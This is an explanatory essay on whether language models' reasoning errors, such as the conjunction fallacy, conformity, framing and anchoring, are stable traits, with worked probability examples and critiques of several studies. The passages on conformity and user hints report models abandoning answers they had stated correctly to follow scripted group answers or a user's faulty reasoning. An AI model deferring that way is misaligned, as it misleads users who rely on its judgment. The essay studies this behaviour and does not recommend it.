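Collecting more responses to the original prompt can't decide between these explanations. A model that recites a memorized answer repeats its error as reliably as a model with a general tendency. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model has a stable tendency toward the conjunction fallacy. With the tendency, the Linda problem would come out wrong with probability 0.9. Without it, the problem would still come out wrong with probability 0.4, for one of the other reasons. After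 a wrong result, the probability of the trait is

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49

A thousand more responses to the Linda problem would leave the probability that the model has the trait at about 0.49. If the model also failed a new problem with invented content, that probability would rise to 0.89, assuming the chance of failing the new problem is 0.8 with the trait and 0.1 without it. These numbers are made up, but they show why testing a second kind of prompt gives more evidence than collecting more responses to the first.

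### Acting out a famous experiment

Classic psychology experiments and their results appear many times in the text that models learn from. A model that recognizes the Linda problem may give the textbook solution, which hides a bias, or repeat the subjects' well-known error, which makes the model appear biased.

Experiments released in August 2026, totaling 41,904 trials, varied two features of each task to distinguish between these possibilities. The prompt either named the psychological effect under study or presented the task as routine, and the material was either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure.

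One of the tasks was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people secretly working for the experimenter give the same wrong answer to an easy question about the length of lines. About a third of real participants then give that answer too. In the version for language models, scripted answers replaced the other people, and the invented material used strings of symbols instead of lines.

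The table gives results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Conformity is the share of answers that follow the group. The framing and sunk cost scores are differences in percentage points between two versions of a choice. The anchoring index is 0 if the irrelevant number has no effect and 1 if the estimate moves as far as the number does.

| Effect | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
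|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% | about 37% |
| Framing | about 0 | 62 | about 0 | 79 | about 50 |
| Sunk cost | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 35 |
| Anchoring index | 0 | 0 | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.0 | about 0.49 |

The model conformed far more than people do on the named conformity task but not on the unnamed one, so a researcher who ran only one task would have missed the difference. When the model conformed, it often stated the correct answer first and then switched to the group's, so it had not misjudged the lines.

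Anchoring depended instead on what the question was about. The anchor had no effect when the model could already answer the question, but the model returned it almost unchanged when asked about something that doesn't exist. Whether the second result is a bias is debatable, because if someone asks for the price of an imaginary commodity and mentions a number, that number is the only information available.

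The experimenters ran only the conformity task on more than one model, and the two Llama models tested alongside gpt-oss-120B hardly conformed under either label. The framing task used one textbook scenario and one invented scenario, so the rise from 62 to 79 points could come from the particular stories. Naming the experiment also differs from letting a model recognize it, because the words "conformity experiment" may work as an instruction to conform. Giving a task the wrong name would help to distinguish the effect of the words from the effect of recognition, but the experimenters had not yet tried that.

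### Problems the model already knows

A model may also have learned the solution to a puzzle without learning to solve puzzles of that kind. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) looked for this by giving eight models 70 probability exercises, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 0.96 on 50 standard exercises from a university textbook, but 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive ones. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking scored highest on the counterintuitive exercises, at 0.84.

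The models solved nearly all the famous paradoxes, but their performance fell by more than 20 percent on average on disguised versions that changed the story and kept the same mathematical structure.

One exercise also changed the structure of the problem. In the original Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers to let the contestant switch. Switching wins two times out of three. In the altered version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable "golden" sheep. The contestant wants the golden sheep, but the host can't tell the two sheep apart. The host opens a random unchosen door that hides a sheep, and the sheep turns out to be the ordinary one.

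If the contestant first picked the golden sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant first picked the car, the host would have revealed it only half the time. If the contestant first picked the ordinary sheep, the host could not have revealed it. The probability that the first door hides the golden sheep is therefore

(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0) = 2/3

so the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch", the solution to the famous problem. Repeating this prompt could easily produce 20 wrong answers out of 20, but they would be evidence of a misapplied memory, not of the human mistake in the Monty Hall problem, which is to see no advantage in switching.

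The gap between 0.96 and 0.59 doesn't measure bias, because the counterintuitive exercises may simply be harder, and most of them asked for an open answer, so a wrong answer need not be the one a bias predicts. The sample of 20 exercises is also small. A model that solves 12 of them has a 95 percent Wilson interval from 0.39 to 0.78. But some of the stronger models recognized and named the original problem despite the changed wording, so the fall of 20 percent may understate how much they depend on familiar wording.

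When a problem is familiar to a model, its correct answers can be as misleading in a binomial test as its errors. GPT-4, for example, recognized the Linda problem as a test of the conjunction fallacy when the wording was close to the original, but committed the fallacy when the case changed slightly. Researchers should therefore write new scenarios even when the model does well on the classic one.

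### Whether the answer is a mistake

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Cognitive bias in large language models* that the case for many alleged biases is weaker than it looks. He counts a model's behavior as a cognitive bias if the same behavior would be a bias in a person. Any argument that a behavior is not a bias in people should then apply to models too, unless people and models differ in some relevant way.

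Thorstad's first case is the Wason card task, in which people test the rule that a vowel on one side of a card means an even number on the other. People tend to turn over E and 4 instead of E and 7, and an older model, Chinchilla, also tended to turn over the equivalent of the 4. In 1994, the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater defended the human choice, suggesting that people want to find out whether vowels and even numbers go together at all and assume both are rare.

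Suppose that 10 percent of cards have a vowel and 20 percent have an even number. If the rule holds, half the cards showing an even number have a vowel on the back. If letters and numbers are unrelated, only 10 percent do. For cards showing an odd number, the figures are 0 and 10 percent. Turning over the 4 is therefore a much better way to distinguish the two possibilities than turning over the 7.

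The defense depends on the assumption that vowels and even numbers are rare. If half of the cards have vowels and half have even numbers, the chance of finding a vowel behind the 4 is 100 percent if the rule is true and 50 percent if letters and numbers are unrelated. For the 7, the chances are 0 and 50 percent, so the two cards are equally informative. The task shows one vowel, one consonant, one even number and one odd number, which gives little reason to assume rarity. The defense also fits badly with a prompt that explicitly asks which cards could break the rule. Chinchilla moved toward the logical answer after further training on the task. Thorstad takes this as evidence that it could learn the logical reading and had not been using it before.

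The second case is stronger. Ruixi Lin and Hwee Tou Ng trained GPT-3 to sort descriptions of drug pairs into five categories. In the training data, 85.2 percent of the pairs were labeled "no interaction". Lin and Ng then replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and treated any departure from 20 percent per category as availability bias, the overuse of information that comes easily to mind. After training on the full data set, the model put 72 percent of these empty descriptions into "no interaction". Thorstad replies that a model with no other information should rely on what it has learned about how common each category is. By that standard, Lin and Ng mistook the chance baseline of 20 percent for the normative one, which is 85.2 percent, and the model's 72 percent is too low.

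The third case concerns models that write computer code. Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt put a tempting but incorrect solution before each programming problem, and found that the models copied parts of it and became less accurate. Thorstad objects that the misleading code was relevant, since it often began with lines from the correct solution, and that programmers rarely try to trick their tools. Using such code is reasonable up to a point, so anyone who claims the models have an anchoring bias has to show that they relied on it *too much*. This is a fair demand, although the loss of accuracy still matters to users whether or not it counts as anchoring bias.

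Critics say this style of argument explains away every error. Daniel Kahneman complained that its defenders recognize only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". Thorstad accepts that some biases are real, and in a blog post, *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), describes a framing effect in language models as well supported by evidence and undesirable. Framing is a good example for the critics because two descriptions of the same outcomes contain the same information, and it is hard to see what a reasonable person could learn from the difference in wording.

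In the Linda problem, some people may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", and under that reading choosing the conjunction isn't a mistake. A version that describes Linda as a bank teller whether or not she is a feminist rules out this reading, and most people still got it wrong. A researcher who uses a clarified version can answer much of Thorstad's objection in advance.

### An argument from machine errors to human rationality

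Psychologists have long taken systematic errors as evidence that people don't reason with probabilities. According to an argument from the time of GPT-4, such errors are poor evidence that a mind isn't probabilistic, because GPT-4 makes the same ones even though it is a probabilistic system and performs very well on difficult exams. On this view, the errors may even be side effects of reasoning well with limited information.

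GPT-4 made several of the errors. When it had to choose the larger of two American cities, its average confidence was 73 percent, but it was right in only 18 of 34 cases. When it wrote sequences of coin flips, it switched between heads and tails 60.8 percent of the time, while a fair coin switches 50 percent of the time. It was also shown two series of marbles drawn from a bag. Each series had ten red and ten green marbles, so its final confidence that the bag was mostly red should have been 50 percent both times. Instead, it was 61.5 percent when the red ones came early and 35 percent when the green ones did.

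The obvious reply is that GPT-4 reproduces human errors because it learned from human writing. Defenders of the argument answer that an imitator would be about as capable as the average internet user, and GPT-4 was far more capable. But a system that predicts text adapts to the context rather than imitating an average person. It can continue an exam as an expert would and a casual puzzle as most people would.

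The argument also has a gap. A language model is probabilistic in the sense that it assigns probabilities to the next word, but that doesn't mean it has coherent probabilities for whether Linda is a bank teller. The argument still supports the modest conclusion that a biased answer doesn't reveal the process that produced it.

Thorstad also argues, following Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues, that if two very different kinds of mind give the same answer to a problem, that is some evidence that the answer is reasonable. The evidence would be much stronger if neither had learned from the other.

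### Personas, hints and other context

In the August 2026 experiments, one added sentence changed several results. Describing the model as skeptical and comfortable disagreeing with others eliminated conformity in all three models. In gpt-oss-120B, it also reversed the framing effect on the named tasks, from 62 points to −32 on the textbook version. Describing the model as warm and cooperative raised conformity on the named textbook task from 83.3 to 96.7 percent. With the same description, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2 percent of cases on the named textbook version but only 3.8 percent on the invented one.

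These sentences come close to telling the model what to do, so their effect is not surprising. But they show that an error rate can depend on an instruction that a company may have placed before every conversation. Personas that describe only age, sex, education and place of residence seem to matter much less, and had no clear effect on error rates in an earlier test of GPT-5.

A hint from the user can also produce an error. Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to their exercises under the heading "My take". Accuracy fell by 11 percent relative to the original results when the hint was only a number, and by 34 percent when it included faulty reasoning that another model had produced. A model that fails only after such a hint is deferring to the user, even if a cognitive bias would produce the same wrong answer.

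Some prompts ask the model to behave like a human. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports how models answer when they stand in for particular people. On the 6-point version of the Linda problem, the average human ratings for "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" were about one point apart. DeepSeek V4-Flash rated them 2.46 and 4.72, a gap more than twice as large, and gpt-oss-120B rated them 2.27 and 3.50. But a model that imitates a person is supposed to reproduce that person's errors, so these results are weak evidence of how it would judge probabilities when it isn't imitating anyone.

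### The same prompt months later

In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, an early comparison of models' answers over time, Talboy and Fuller (2023) gave ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard the same prompts in March and August 2023, and added GPT-4 in August. One prompt asked for the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. ChatGPT 3.5 got it right in March and wrong in August, while Bard did the opposite. Both models showed a framing effect in March, but Bard no longer did in August.

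Thorstad accepts Talboy and Fuller's framing study as good evidence, but it is weaker than that suggests because it reports only one answer for each model, prompt and date. If a model's error rate stays at 0.7, two single responses will still disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The reversals between dates could therefore reflect changes to the models or chance alone. To detect a drop in the error rate from 0.9 to 0.7 with 80 percent power, a researcher needs about 62 responses on each date.

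Talboy and Fuller's prompts began by asking the model to imagine being a human without reference materials, which may have encouraged human errors. At least one of the answers they count as correct is also doubtful. After reading that Steve is shy and withdrawn, the models had to say how likely he was to have each of five jobs, and Talboy and Fuller count equal probabilities as correct. But a careful reasoner would use both the description and general knowledge about how many people do each job, and would have no reason to rate all five jobs equally likely.

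A person retested after five months has had experiences that could have changed their answers, whereas a fixed model version doesn't change between tests. Its error rate should stay the same as long as the provider's software and settings do, so repeating the test under those conditions mainly reveals sampling noise. A product name such as ChatGPT may refer to a different model by the time of the retest, so a repeated error can show that the product still gives the biased answer, but not that one model has kept the tendency.

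Reviews of reliability report mixed results. According to Ye and colleagues, models taking multiple-choice personality tests often score above 0.8 on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well answers to different items agree. But the same models can give quite different answers when researchers reword the items or change their format. These findings are compatible because a model's answers may be consistent within one format and still shift together when the format changes. In *Humanizing LLMs*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also find reproducible personality patterns under specific prompts but considerable variation across tasks and settings. Most of this work concerns personality, values and opinions, so it is only indirect evidence about reasoning errors.

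### Conjunction errors in GPT-5

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on the conjunction fallacy. The study used questions that Americans had answered shortly before the 2020 presidential election, such as how likely Joe Biden was to win Ohio, or to win both Ohio and Missouri. GPT-5 answered 78 such questions for each of 553 personas matched to the human participants, or 43,134 judgments in all.

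GPT-5 rated a conjunction above one of its parts in 18.8 percent of cases, compared with 58.5 percent for people. It almost never rated a conjunction above both parts, which people did in more than a fifth of their judgments. GPT-5's rate of conjunction errors fell to 12.9 percent in a smaller control experiment about the 2028 election, with no named candidates. Its knowledge of the 2020 result therefore can't explain why it made so few errors.

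An error rate of 18.8 percent is well above the normative baseline of zero, but it may overstate the problem. Most of GPT-5's errors were small, and even an excess of one percentage point counted as an error. GPT-5 could also see only its seven most recent answers, so its estimate for Ohio was often out of view by the time it judged "Ohio and Missouri". If its estimates vary by a few points from one request to the next, its estimate for a conjunction can exceed its estimate for one of the parts by chance. Rathkopf (2026) argues in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that auxiliary factors can make a competent model perform badly, and warns against overlooking such obstacles.

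The memory limit may have helped GPT-5 elsewhere. Its probabilities for a Biden win and a Trump win in the same state added up to almost exactly 100 percent. The six single-state questions came first and all fitted into the seven-answer window, so the model could check its answers against each other.

Imannezhad and colleagues also looked at disjunctions, such as Biden winning Ohio *or* Missouri. A disjunction can't be less probable than either of its parts, but GPT-5 rated it lower in 18.7 percent of cases. Across personas, the average sizes of the two kinds of error correlated at 0.97, compared with 0.03 for people. Imannezhad and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism causes both, which would fit a stable trait. They add that the correlation could be an artifact of GPT-5's very low error rates.

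Arithmetic offers another explanation. Probability theory links the two kinds of statement by the rule

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose GPT-5 gives Biden a 10 percent chance in Missouri, 80 percent in Michigan and 12 percent in both. The conjunction is 2 points too high. If the model follows the rule for the disjunction, it gets 10 + 80 − 12 = 78 percent, which is 2 points below its estimate for Michigan. Each conjunction error then produces a disjunction error of the same size, and the correlation would be 1 even if the original errors were random. A better test for a common tendency would compare conjunction errors on elections with conjunction errors on quite different subjects.

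GPT-5 answered these questions in November 2025. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the models released in late 2026, so GPT-5's error rates shouldn't be applied to GPT-6 Astra or other models from that time.

### The case for calling it a trait

Models can still have stable tendencies, and the consistent absence of a bias is one of them. Gpt-oss-120B showed practically no sunk cost effect under any combination of label, content and persona, and Pagliaro found the effect weak or negligible in all eight models. Because the bias was absent across so many conditions, a researcher can reasonably expect it to be absent on the next sunk cost problem.

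The model's anchoring was also stable once the conditions were specified. It ignored anchors on facts it knew and followed them on invented quantities, under both labels and with all three personas. These results fit the description "the model adopts a suggested number when it has no knowledge of its own" much better than "the model has an anchoring bias." Human traits often need similar conditions, as when someone is reliably shy with strangers but talkative at home.

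A stable tendency isn't necessarily irrational. Following the anchor on invented quantities was among the most stable tendencies in these experiments, and it may be reasonable. The framing effect is harder to defend as rational, but it was less stable. It appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, and one sentence reversed it.

The share of biased answers varied widely across the models that Knipper and colleagues tested, which is another reason to talk about traits. If these differences are lasting, a model that gives many biased answers on one half of the scenarios should also give many on the other half. The researcher should split the data by scenario rather than by response, because having variants of the same story in both halves would exaggerate the agreement.

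The most direct test for a single model is to predict its answers to new prompts. After finding an error on one set of prompts, the researcher can write 20 new scenarios and, before collecting responses, predict that the model will give mostly biased answers to at least 15 of them. If each scenario were equally likely to produce mostly biased or mostly unbiased answers, this prediction would be correct only 2 percent of the time.

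Some of the new scenarios should require the model to act, for instance by allocating a budget, rather than only answer a puzzle. Ye and colleagues compared models' statements with their chosen actions and found inconsistencies across several domains. A model that explains the sunk cost fallacy correctly may still keep funding a failing project, and the reverse is also possible.
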